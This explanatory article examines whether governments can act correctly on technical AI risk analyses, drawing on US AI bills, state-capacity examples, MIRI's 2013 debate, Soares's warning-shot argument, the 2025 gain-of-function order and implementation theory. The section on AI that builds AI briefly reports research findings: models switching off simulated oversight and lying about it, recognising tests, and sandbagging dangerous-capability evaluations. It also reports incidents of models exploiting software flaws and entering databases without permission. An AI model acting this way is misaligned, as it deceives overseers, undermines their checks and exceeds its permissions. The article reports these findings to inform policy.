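# Can governments be expected to act correctly on advanced technical analyses of AI risk?

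## What would governments have to do to act on an AI risk analysis?

An AI risk analysis is a technical argument or forecast about how advanced AI could cause large-scale harm and what would prevent it. Some analyses deal with misuse, such as someone using a model to help make a pathogen, and others with AI systems that act in ways nobody intended. Many conclude that governments should do something, such as fund research, inspect companies, forbid a certain kind of model, or sign a treaty. Whether governments can be expected to do these things well depends a good deal on what each one requires.

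### An example: AI that helps to build AI

One AI risk is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, treats it as one of the main risks at the frontier of the technology. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), lists AI that creates or improves other AI models on its own as one possible source.

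The argument about that source is roughly that AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones, and hand over more of the work as the models improve. Developers train a model on data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and training can leave it with aims they did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A model with a flaw like this could pass it on to the successor it helps build, or make it worse. Because the successor is more capable, people check less of its work and understand less of what they check. After a few quick rounds of development, nobody may be able to correct the system. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, use "recursive self-improvement" to mean the point at which AI does all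 of the research and development, and warn of a possible "intelligence explosion", a runaway growth in what AI can do. The remedies that follow are to keep people in charge of the research, test models before anyone uses them for it, and perhaps limit how fast capabilities may grow.

Good evidence supports parts of this. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some switched off simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Some models can tell a test from real use. In other experiments that Bengio and colleagues review, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that a high score would restrict their deployment. Real incidents had also occurred by late 2026. Ziosi and colleagues mention models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and models that got into outside databases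 without permission.

Nobody has seen the whole sequence, ending with a system that people cannot bring back under control, so that part is inference. Using evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues thought that the systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities, and that nobody could yet say whether those abilities would grow into a real risk of losing control. The incidents of 2026 make their view of those abilities look dated, but only the disaster itself would settle where the trend leads. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers risk entrenching measures that do not work if they act early, and leaving everyone exposed if they wait for proof.

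### How this differs from closing a bridge

For comparison, suppose an inspector finds a crack in a bridge, photographs it and shows the picture to the head of the roads department, who can see the crack too. One office has the power to close the bridge, and it needs some barriers and a sign to do so. If the inspector was wrong, drivers take a detour for a week. The decision depends on theory about how steel fails, but engineers settled that theory long ago, and the department can always hire another engineer to check.

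Little of that carries over to the AI case. The action is elaborate, meaning it has many dependent parts, requires several organisations to carry it out, and fails if important details are wrong. For example, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would have the US standards institute (NIST), the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies agree on AI hazard levels and safeguards for each, and publish them within six months. Independent examiners inside the companies would then check the safeguards, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. If the hazard levels were badly chosen, every later step would be undermined.

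The action must also be correct, because a law on the right subject can still make matters worse. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft arguably made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it was with no bill. Perry and Uuk (2019) argue more generally in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* that the process of turning a proposal into a working policy often distorts it, and can even make it work against its purpose.

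Governments would also have to act on a theory that the people acting on it cannot check for themselves. A senator cannot look at an unintended goal inside a model the way the roads chief can look at the crack in a bridge. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Adam Schiff, a US senator from California who later introduced one of the stricter AI bills, admitted to being "far from an expert" after four years of learning from researchers and companies. Much of the expertise is in the companies that the policy would restrain. Some models also behave differently when they are being tested, which a bridge does not do.

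### The chain from warning to result

Six things have to go right between a warning and a good result:

1. The analysis is sound.
2. It reaches decision-makers.
3. They believe it.
4. They choose a fitting policy.
5. Agencies carry it out.
6. Someone notices errors and corrects them.

Textbook accounts of policymaking, such as the one Perry and Uuk use, start with identifying a problem, then move to adopting a policy and evaluating it. The chain of steps here starts earlier because, with AI, people dispute whether the warning is sound.

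One example is a rule that a developer may not release a model above some level of capability until it has passed a government test. By December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed several similar rules, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from three members of the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model. The FRONTIER Act, like MONITOR, would leave testing to independent organisations, and it sets no binding federal safety standards.

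A sound analysis requires knowing which abilities make a model dangerous, and at what level. Bengio and colleagues list this among the gaps in the evidence: researchers find it hard to say where mandatory safeguards should begin, and abilities may combine in ways that nobody yet understands well. The analysis also has to identify when the danger begins. If the worry is a model that works on its own successor, it starts when the company first uses that model internally, which may be well before any customer sees it. A test before public release would then come too late. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal as well as external deployment, apparently for this reason.

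Somebody must then turn the technical argument into something legislators' staff can use, and get it to the few people who control the agenda. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement titled Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill to have a federal body track AI that develops later AI, as a direct response to the statement. Most analyses have far less support. Schiff had been hearing about an existential threat for years, but was not sure that everyone in Congress had.

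Governments would have to believe a warning as well as hear it. Officials who cannot check the argument have to judge the people who make it, and those people disagree, sometimes with a great deal of money at stake. A warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe that shows a danger to be real, can help persuade officials. After a hack by an OpenAI model in the summer of 2026, House members proposed to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. But a hack is evidence that a model can hack and that its makers failed to prevent it, and nobody can tell from it whether a test before release would have caught the problem or what the test should have contained.

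A policy that applies to AI models above some level of capability has to define that level in terms a court can apply. Capability is hard to measure in advance, so drafters use proxies. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, the bill's basic duties began once a developer trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Heavier duties applied to companies with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. Rep. Obernolte's office published praise of the spending test for sparing smaller innovators the paperwork.

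Training computation can be a poor measure of what a model can do. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a study of improvements that developers make after the main training, such as better prompting or access to tools. Most of these improved performance as much as a fivefold or greater increase in training computation would, often for less than 1% of the original training cost. Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, below the threshold of 10²⁶, and adds an improvement worth a fivefold increase. On the tasks it helps with, the model now performs like one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the threshold, but a rule that counts only training operations still doesn't cover it. The drafters also have to decide what counts as failing the test, and whether a model needs another test after its developer changes it.

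If they get all that right, an agency must still hire people who can test a leading model, give them computers and secure premises, obtain the model early enough, and finish testing while the results still matter. Several governments have testing offices to build on, but a power to refuse approval also requires regulations. Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, cites a finding by Congress's audit office that US agencies take four years on average to make a rule through public notice and comment. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary halt a model almost immediately in an emergency, but most of its other measures would wait 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. Testers must also know how to interpret their results, and the official who signs the approval must understand that a pass is weaker evidence than it sounds. Bengio and colleagues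 describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world.

The first version of such a rule will contain mistakes, and finding them requires information about what models do after release from companies that have reasons to withhold it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires some of this reporting. Developers must report critical safety incidents, which include loss of control according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), to the state's emergency services office. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, they have fifteen days to report, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025)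 that the state has no systematic way to check compliance, and expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Even a correct report has no effect unless someone is responsible for acting on it. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose new fraud-detection system flagged fake firms. Inspectors confirmed through site visits that the firms did not exist, but follow-up was still slow and inconsistent because the department had no clear procedure for tracking the flags or acting on them.

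### State capacity, and who "the government" is

The tax department lacked state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided. State capacity includes staff, skill, money, information and authority, and a government can have plenty of some and very little of others. Pahlka describes a contest that the Defense Digital Service, a technology team in the Pentagon, held in 2017 to find security flaws in its software. Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers, and the team wanted to hire him. A personnel officer turned him down after failing to match the programming tools on his résumé to the wording of the job description. Cable was advised to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and apply again. He eventually got the job after increasingly senior officials stepped in. The Pentagon had the money, the authority and the right candidate, but it could not recognise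 his skill through its own procedures. The US government has since loosened the hiring rules for AI posts.

More capacity can make a government too powerful. Bullock and colleagues borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that free societies survive between a state too weak to govern and a state too strong for its citizens to restrain. Powers to inspect and halt private research move a state towards the strong side, which is one reason legislatures make them subject to appeals and time limits.

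Nor is "the government" one actor. A release test in the United States would need something from at least six kinds of body.

| Body | What it can do | Its part in a release test |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Pass laws, vote money | Create the duty to test, and fund the testers |
| President and White House | Direct agencies, choose their heads, negotiate abroad | Decide how hard to press, and with whom in charge |
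| Agencies | Write regulations, inspect, license | Run or supervise the test, and grant or refuse approval |
| Courts | Interpret laws, suspend or overturn decisions | Hear the company that thinks the agency overstepped |
| US states | Pass and enforce their own laws | Add requirements, or act where Congress has not |
| Allied countries | Pass their own laws, share findings | Keep a blocked model from simply appearing elsewhere |

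These bodies can disagree. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, ranks California and the federal government as the two jurisdictions best able to bind frontier developers by law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a period when the federal government actively opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. The three bills in Congress in December 2026 would all leave stronger state laws in force. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office presented this as an advantage of the SAFE AI Act, describing it as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A developer could therefore pass a federal test and still violate California law.

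Which plans for AI are worth pursuing depends on how much of this a government can do, which writers on AI risk debated in 2013 and again in 2022. Some plans rely heavily on the state. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate to have the government, rather than companies, set binding safety standards, with mandatory independent evaluations. That helps only if the government can write good standards. California's approach requires less of officials, who verify safeguards that companies design themselves. Other proposals hardly need competent officials. Perry and Uuk mention self-regulation among AI researchers and reliance on existing tort law, under which injured people sue for damages. A court in such a case doesn't have to foresee the harm, because it has already happened, but that would be too late for an irreversible loss of control.

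## What are the arguments for and against expecting governments to cope?

Writers on AI risk took up this question before governments had done much about AI, so they argued mostly from how leaders had handled other dangers. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group concerned with AI risk, asked whether the world's political and business "elites" would manage the arrival of human-level AI well without special efforts by outsiders. In *Elites and AI*, a collection of opinions on the question, he answered "probably not". He had also set out an argument for hope, whose basic structure he credited to Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk. Muehlhauser did not accept the argument, and he warned that Shulman might not accept the details either.

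### The argument for hope

The argument has three premises:

1. Visible signals will probably come before human-level AI does.
2. If the signals come, leaders will probably take safety measures.
3. If leaders take safety measures, the measures will be enough.

Small doubts about each premise add up. If each had an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were true, the chance that all three were true would be only about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

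The case for expecting visible signals is that new ideas in AI usually take years of tweaking to work well, and that performance in vision, speech and games had mostly risen smoothly. Muehlhauser still put the chance of getting no visible signals above 10%. The premise that there would be visible signals has held up best. The statement by AI company employees and the hacking incidents of 2026 were hard to miss, although a company could be much further ahead internally than anyone outside knows.

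There are precedents for leaders responding to such risks, such as asteroid-tracking programmes and the large sums governments spend on climate change. Leaders also have a selfish reason to act, because an AI catastrophe of the kind these writers feared would kill them and their families too. Muehlhauser was doubtful because he thought leaders often fail to act effectively even with plenty of warning. He was thinking of the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War.

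Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, was more hopeful. He told Muehlhauser that people's ability to avert bad outcomes had surprised him. Armies had used only two nuclear weapons, for example, although more than 10,000 existed. He also thought that powerful people tended to be unusually rational, and that they would learn more about the dangers of AI over time. The nuclear record is hard to interpret, though, because one lapse could have ended it and outsiders can't easily tell whether luck or good decisions prevented one.

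The economist James Miller doubted that self-interest would make people careful. He compared investing in dangerous AI to betting on a horse that pays five times the stake but wins only one race in ten. On average the gambler gets back half the money, so the bet is bad. But if the world ends when the horse loses, money is worthless in that case, so the gambler can consider only the case where the horse wins, and the bet looks excellent. This reasoning applies best to a small investor, whose stake makes no difference to whether the world ends. A government can change the odds for everybody, which gives it more reason to care about them.

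But Miller also worried that governments would face a prisoner's dilemma. The United States and China might both be safer if both developed AI slowly, yet each might prefer to go fast whatever the other did, to win the race or avoid losing it. His fellow economist Robin Hanson called Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely, without explaining why. Anna Salamon, then at MIRI, argued that Germany would have benefited from getting the atomic bomb first, but nobody benefits if an AI escapes human control and kills everyone. If both governments believed that the winner of the race would probably die with the loser, neither would have much reason to race. So the disagreement is partly about whether governments would believe this.

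Supporters of the argument suggested that the measures might be enough because leaders could find good advice through simple signs of quality, such as Nobel prizes, and early AI systems could help solve the safety problems of later ones. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected that before people faced any given problem in controlling AI, they would have faced a slightly easier one, where failure did slightly less harm. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to improve control while it is poor. If he was right, governments might not have to do very much.

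The cryptographer Wei Dai thought that even steady progress could end badly. In his scenario, AI and the methods for controlling it would both seem to improve until some system became intelligent enough to escape control, and a last-minute attempt to slow development would come too late. Christiano's argument depends on the early problems being good practice for the late ones. Models that can tell when they are being tested are slight evidence for Dai's view, because developers could do well on the easy problems without learning what they need for the hard ones.

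Muehlhauser thought the measures would probably fall short, but he did not explain why. He also warned that his collection contained only quotations he and his helpers had come across, so it was weak evidence about who was right.

### MIRI's search for comparable cases

Muehlhauser cited Iraq and Sinick cited nuclear weapons, and each could have made a longer list. The difficulty is to choose a reference class, meaning the set of past cases that someone treats as comparable to a new one when judging how likely success is. MIRI asked Sinick to look for such cases and published early results in September 2013. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* gives six features of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, that a useful historical case should largely share:

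- It may become a major threat at a somewhat unpredictable time.
- The world will have very little experience of it by then.
- A good outcome may depend on solving a hard problem of global coordination.
- Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
- Policymakers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem.
- Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

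Sinick learned most from the 2008 financial crisis. It took people by surprise, and preventing it would have required many separate groups to coordinate, though within one country rather than worldwide. It was less novel than AGI, since financial crises happen fairly regularly. It also threatened few people's lives, and some of the key figures collected large bonuses. Still, a recession hurts most businesses and workers, including many people in power, and those people did not foresee the crisis and prevent it.

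Sinick thought two of the reasons could apply to AI. First, senior officials had been overconfident and paid too little attention to unlikely disasters. Larry Summers and others ignored warnings from Brooksley Born, a financial regulator, about excessive borrowing. Second, no agency was responsible for some of the risks, so everyone could assume that someone else was. He concluded that the crisis was a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers would deal with AI risk successfully.

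Climate change turned out to be a worse comparison than Muehlhauser's list of failures had implied. Most of the harm will fall on poor people in poor countries, so the policymakers who could prevent it have less at stake personally, and the expected damage is far smaller than what MIRI feared from AGI. Failure on climate change is therefore weak evidence of how leaders would respond to a threat to their own lives. The eradication of smallpox in 1979 is also weak evidence for optimism. The disease had been around for millennia, several countries had already eliminated it at home, and rich countries could save money by eradicating it everywhere. The United States had spent about $100 million on routine smallpox vaccination in 1968 alone.

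The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a better test of self-interest, because leaders on both sides had strong personal reasons to avoid a nuclear war. Sinick found that they still made many poor decisions before and during the crisis. He argued that even if the chance of all-out war was only about 1%, running that risk was evidence against expecting elites to handle AI well. But the crisis ended without a war, so a defender of the elites could cite it as evidence for the opposite view.

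All of this work was cursory. Sinick's view of the financial crisis came from one book, *After the Music Stopped* by the economist Alan Blinder. MIRI called his judgment on Cuba only a guess, and said it could not draw confident conclusions about policymakers and AGI from so few cases. He had looked only briefly at the ozone layer, where governments may have acted surprisingly fast, and had not yet examined nuclear proliferation or pandemics. The list of features has held up better than the findings, because people who disagree about a case can use it to identify exactly where they disagree.

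### Soares and the pandemic as a practice run

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Nate Soares of MIRI, writing as So8res (2022), treated the COVID-19 pandemic as a test of how governments react to a warning shot. In early 2021 he had advised people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, to practice for AI by trying to make governments sane about biological risk.

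His main example was gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily between people. Scientists who do it hope to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines in advance. Critics fear that an altered virus will escape from a laboratory. Some think this is how COVID-19 began, while others think the evidence points to an animal origin.

Soares argued that the world had just had a warning shot that killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. He thought stopping gain-of-function research should be far easier than restraining AI, because governments often pay for the research themselves and few people want it. He said the economic forces behind it were half a dozen researchers who think it is "cool and might be helpful". AI has enormous commercial forces behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is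 more abstract. Yet governments kept funding the risky research, and by his account the people trying to change this had achieved "approximately nothing". If governments could not stop this research after a real disaster, he saw little reason to expect them to restrain AI after an AI incident.

Some readers doubted that governments had seen the pandemic as a warning about laboratories, since officials mostly believed that the virus came from animals and banning laboratory work would have seemed irrelevant. Rob Bensinger, Soares's colleague, replied that governments were also neglecting vaccine development, which helps against natural viruses as much as engineered ones. He added that going from a virus that may have leaked to one that did is a small step for officials, much smaller than going from an early AI accident to the idea of a superintelligent system with the wrong goals. Oliver Habryka,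 who runs the forum where Soares posted, expected people to explain away an AI incident too, for instance by blaming it on one company's evil chief executive.

### Does failing at an easy task predict failing at a hard one?

Soares assumes that a government's success depends mainly on how difficult the problem is. Daniel Kokotajlo, now well known for AI forecasts, questioned this in a reply to Soares. He pointed out that a government is large and varied, and can be competent at one thing while failing at another that is objectively easier. He suggested that perhaps a 10% hope of sane behaviour on AI was still reasonable, and asked for the best historical examples of governments doing well on problems harder than COVID-19.

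One commenter offered the slow spread of nuclear weapons as a counterexample. States have much stronger reasons to want a bomb than to want gain-of-function research, so by that measure proliferation was harder to prevent, yet governments largely succeeded there and failed on gain-of-function research. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, answered that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop proliferation and protected many of the countries they had to persuade. Others recalled the philosopher Anders Sandberg's summary that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". By that rule, gain-of-function research looks easy to ban, which strengthens Soares's point that governments should have managed it, but AI looks very hard to ban.

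A failure at something easy is still some evidence of incompetence, and the argument is about how much. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone starts out thinking a government is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at managing dangerous technology. A competent government would have a 60% chance of stopping gain-of-function research after a pandemic, and an incompetent one a 10% chance. If the government does nothing, the probability that it is competent falls from 50% to 31%, since (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31. That is a real drop, but it leaves a good deal of hope. Someone who thinks competence on viruses has little to do with competence on AI should lower their estimate for AI by less.

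If hardly anyone pushed for a ban on gain-of-function research, the lack of one is weaker evidence about what pushing could achieve. Soares wrote of a "valiant effort", but several readers could not name a campaign by effective altruists aimed at this research, and Chan thought that even the effective altruists working on biological risk mostly worked on other things. Soares's defenders answered that AI would require a government to do better than any had done before, and that the pandemic had shown no sign of one improving. They said COVID-19 was never meant as proof that governments get everything wrong.

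### Does AI require anything new from governments?

Chan was also hopeful because governments already knew how to do much of what AI policy people wanted in 2022, such as spending money on computing, sanctioning China or breaking up large technology companies. A government with a lot of momentum in some direction may need only a nudge. Soares had considered a version of this argument, in which the necessary actions are neither very large nor very precise, but said he did not really understand it.

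A government may use familiar tools to do the wrong thing. Another reader objected that breaking up technology companies would give each of them more rivals to race against. Chan also thought that Washington took AI more seriously than COVID-19 because it saw AI as a matter of national security. But a government that takes AI seriously for that reason may mainly want to build it before China does. Someone else brought up the physicist Leo Szilard, who recruited Albert Einstein to help convince governments that an atomic bomb was possible. Once convinced, they built one as fast as they could.

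Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, who both work on AI safety, thought Soares was focusing on the wrong audience. Hubinger had always hoped that a warning shot would change the behaviour of AI companies that already worried about the risk, rather than produce new laws. Shah expected one to bring more research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to help advocates inside companies get particular safety methods adopted. These changes wouldn't depend on legislatures or agencies. But a company could ignore the warning, and more careful companies may lose ground to it.

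Thomas Larsen, another AI safety researcher, estimated a less than 6% chance that the company path would work. He gave less than a 10% chance to a warning shot happening, 80% to a large shift of effort towards safety if it did, and 70% to that shift being enough. Habryka thought the 80% was so high that he offered to bet against it. Larsen basically agreed with Soares about governments.

The forecaster Eli Lifland made a rougher guess in the same discussion, in October 2022. He asked how likely it was that warning shots would turn a future that was otherwise heading for disaster into a flourishing one, and multiplied four probabilities:

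| What has to happen | Lifland's guess |
|---|---|
| At least one warning shot occurs | 75% |
| People working on AI safety have a good plan for it | 50% |
| They have enough influence to get the plan carried out | 35% |
| The plan makes the difference between disaster and a flourishing future | 5% |

The product is about 0.7%, which Lifland considered fairly high for a single way of reducing AI risk. He wrote the numbers quickly, and the gap between his 75% and Larsen's figure of less than 10% shows how little anyone knew. The total is low mainly because of the last row, where he gave the plan only a 5% chance of solving the problem even if it went ahead, so it is not an estimate of how incompetent governments are. Counting the incidents of 2026 as a warning shot would raise the first row to 100% and the total to about 0.9%.

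### What happened to gain-of-function research

Soares's test case has changed since he wrote. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It directed agencies to end federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and to suspend funding for it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The White House science office had 120 days to write that policy and 180 days to produce a strategy for research without federal money, along with a proposal for any new laws this required. A 2024 policy had been due to take effect the day after the order was signed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, and universities had already prepared for it.

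The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of this kind of work, moved quickly. On 18 June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) gave grant holders until the end of the month to identify any of their projects that met the definition. In July the agency suspended 40 projects. Britschgi (2025) reported in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that almost none of them involved viruses, which had been the original concern. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a leading critic of the research, said that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu met the definition and should have been on the list. He accused the officials in charge of virology grants of nullifying the order by not reporting them.

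Many of the suspended projects were about tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better tuberculosis treatment, counted at least 22. Most used common methods to study how the bacterium resists drugs or evades the immune system, as it already does in nature. The group cited a *Washington Post* report that NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers considered safe. NIH gave a different account, reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. It said that staff at its infectious disease institute had identified projects that might be covered, then wrongly shortened the list by deciding for themselves which were dangerous, and that Memoli had told them to submit the full list.

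Both opponents and supporters of the research thought that NIH had suspended the wrong projects. Their agreement about how officials carried out the order is more convincing because they disagree about whether the analysis behind it is sound.

The new policy was also very late. It was due on 2 September 2025, 120 days after the order, but the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order. In August 2025, NIH had let go two advisers on the subject. One of them, the geneticist Bryce Nickels, told Britschgi that there was no practical reason to miss the deadline, and described arguments inside the agency about how much the public would see and whether officials could bypass the rules on national security grounds.

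The U.S. policy on high-risk life sciences research bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes and could do serious harm to society. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible and bringing back an extinct one. Researchers must judge their own proposals first, and a single new review body examines the borderline ones. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that officials could apply the policy too permissively, too restrictively or anywhere in between. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from late July, keeps projects flagged in 2025 paused until agencies issue their guidance and set up the review body.

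It is therefore no longer fair to say that the US government has done "approximately nothing." The change also fits an explanation Soares had some sympathy for, that a government's sanity on an issue depends on how senior its advisers are. By 2025 two critics of gain-of-function research, Jay Bhattacharya and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., were running NIH and the health department. They were not the advisers effective altruists had hoped to promote, but they were senior, and they got an order within months.

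What followed is better evidence for Soares's view. The warning reached decision-makers, who believed it and chose a policy. Agencies then carried out the policy badly, and a year later officials had still not sorted out which of the paused projects were dangerous. Soares had picked this task because it was easy, yet the funding ban came more than six years after the pandemic began. But this is one case in one country, and Kokotajlo's point that governments do better on some subjects than others applies to it as much as to COVID-19.

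The ban also does not cover research that the government does not fund. The U.S. Government policy concedes in a footnote that a complete stop would need a new law, and leaves a working group to explore the options. A related policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA has the same limit, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out. In biology, the government could do a good deal by withholding its own money. But the leading AI companies mostly fund their own research, so stopping any of it would probably take the kind of law that Washington still lacks for privately funded work on pathogens.

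## How does a sound plan fail when many offices must carry it out?

The order on gain-of-function research went wrong after the president signed it, when agencies had to carry it out. Political scientists call this stage implementation, and many trace its study to *Implementation*, a 1973 book by Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky about a jobs programme in Oakland, California. Its subtitle includes the phrase "Why It's Amazing that Federal Programs Work At All".

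### The Oakland jobs programme

In 1965 Congress set up the Economic Development Administration (EDA), an agency in the Commerce Department, to help places with persistent unemployment. The EDA chose Oakland partly because officials feared riots there like those in the Watts district of Los Angeles. The city seemed well prepared. In a review of the book *Implementation*, Wicker (1973), who had lived in Oakland for twenty years, remembered a highly competent city manager, a non-political council and a port known worldwide for its container shipping. City officials had given the EDA detailed plans, and within months the agency had committed more than $20 million.

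One of the main projects was an aircraft hangar. The EDA would pay the Port of Oakland, a local public body, to build it. The port would lease it to World Airways, and the airline would hire long-term unemployed residents, most of them from racial minorities. Few knew how to maintain aircraft, so somebody also had to train them. In 1966 the EDA announced that the Oakland effort would produce 3,000 jobs.

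O'Toole (2011), in *The EDA in Oakland*, points out that the plan had money, local people seemed to favour it, and there was little open conflict. But World Airways refused to sign a contract that let the EDA take money back if the airline hired too few people, and agreed only to supply a hiring plan. In 1968 the port estimated that the hangar would cost nearly $5 million more than expected and asked the EDA to cover the increase. The EDA used the request to press the airline about hiring, then turned the request down in early 1969. Around the same time, the airline replaced its hiring plan with one that promised fewer jobs for minorities.

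The training programme needed approval from the airline, the EDA, a state employment department, and units of two other federal departments. After almost two years of reviews, the federal health and education department vetoed it. Contracts for the hangar's architectural plans came only in mid-1971, nearly six years after Congress had acted. By then the hiring effort had produced perhaps 100 jobs, few of which went to the long-term unemployed.

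The mayor of Oakland, John Reading, disputed this account in a letter to the *New York Times*, writing that a marine terminal and an industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40% of them for minorities. The economist William Miernyk looked into the dispute but could not settle it, because the regular employment figures covered five counties, not just Oakland. Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, also thought the EDA had picked a very difficult target, since many of the city's unemployed young people had left school without basic skills. The plan may therefore have been less sound than it looked, and a hangar finished on time might still have employed few of the people it was meant to help.

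### Seventy clearances

Pressman and Wildavsky attributed the programme's failure to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". Officials had to obtain many approvals and then keep everyone to what they had agreed. Pressman and Wildavsky counted about 70 clearances, or points at which a particular office had to agree or act before the programme could continue.

If a programme needs *n* independent clearances and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of them succeed is *pⁿ*.

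| Chance that each clearance succeeds | Chance that all 70 succeed | Clearances needed to make failure more likely than success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 49% | 69 |
| 95% | about 3% | 14 |
| 80% | about 1.6 in ten million | 4 |

If a programme needs the agreement of 70 offices and each agrees 95% of the time, at least one will almost certainly refuse and stop it. This can happen even though each office is cooperative by most standards and every official could honestly report being helpful.

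An office can also agree with a plan and still carry it out badly. Pahlka gives the example of a US law on the security of government software, which offers about 300 protective measures for technical teams to choose from. Managers at several levels must approve each launch, and any one of them can stop it. Most of these managers cannot tell which measures a given system needs, and compliance officers have strong reasons to be cautious, so teams routinely have to adopt all 300. That can add months or years, and it takes time away from testing, which would do more for security. According to Pahlka, the law is sound, but the way officials apply it makes the software less secure.

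A complex plan can fail because the offices that carry it out change it. Suppose 12 offices all approve a plan, but each has an independent 5% chance of changing something essential. The chance that the plan comes out intact is 0.95¹², or about 54%.

### Bowen's reply

Many large federal programmes work, but the table, taken literally, implies that almost none do, so later writers called the result a paradox. In 1982 Elinor Bowen replied that the calculated probability of success is much higher when the assumptions are closer to how officials behave.

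The programme's managers can ask again when an office refuses. If an office agrees with probability *p* each time and the managers can ask *k* times, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* at 80% and three tries, that is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The chance of getting through all 70 clearances is then 0.992⁷⁰, or about 57%, compared with 1.6 in ten million if the managers ask each office only once. With two tries per office it is about 6%, and with four about 89%.

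Managers can also ask for several agreements together. If they combined the 70 clearances into 14 packages of five, and each package had an 80% chance of approval, the chance of getting all 14 approved would be about 4%, even without second tries. That assumes a package is no harder to accept than a single request, which won't always be true, because an office that dislikes one item may reject all five.

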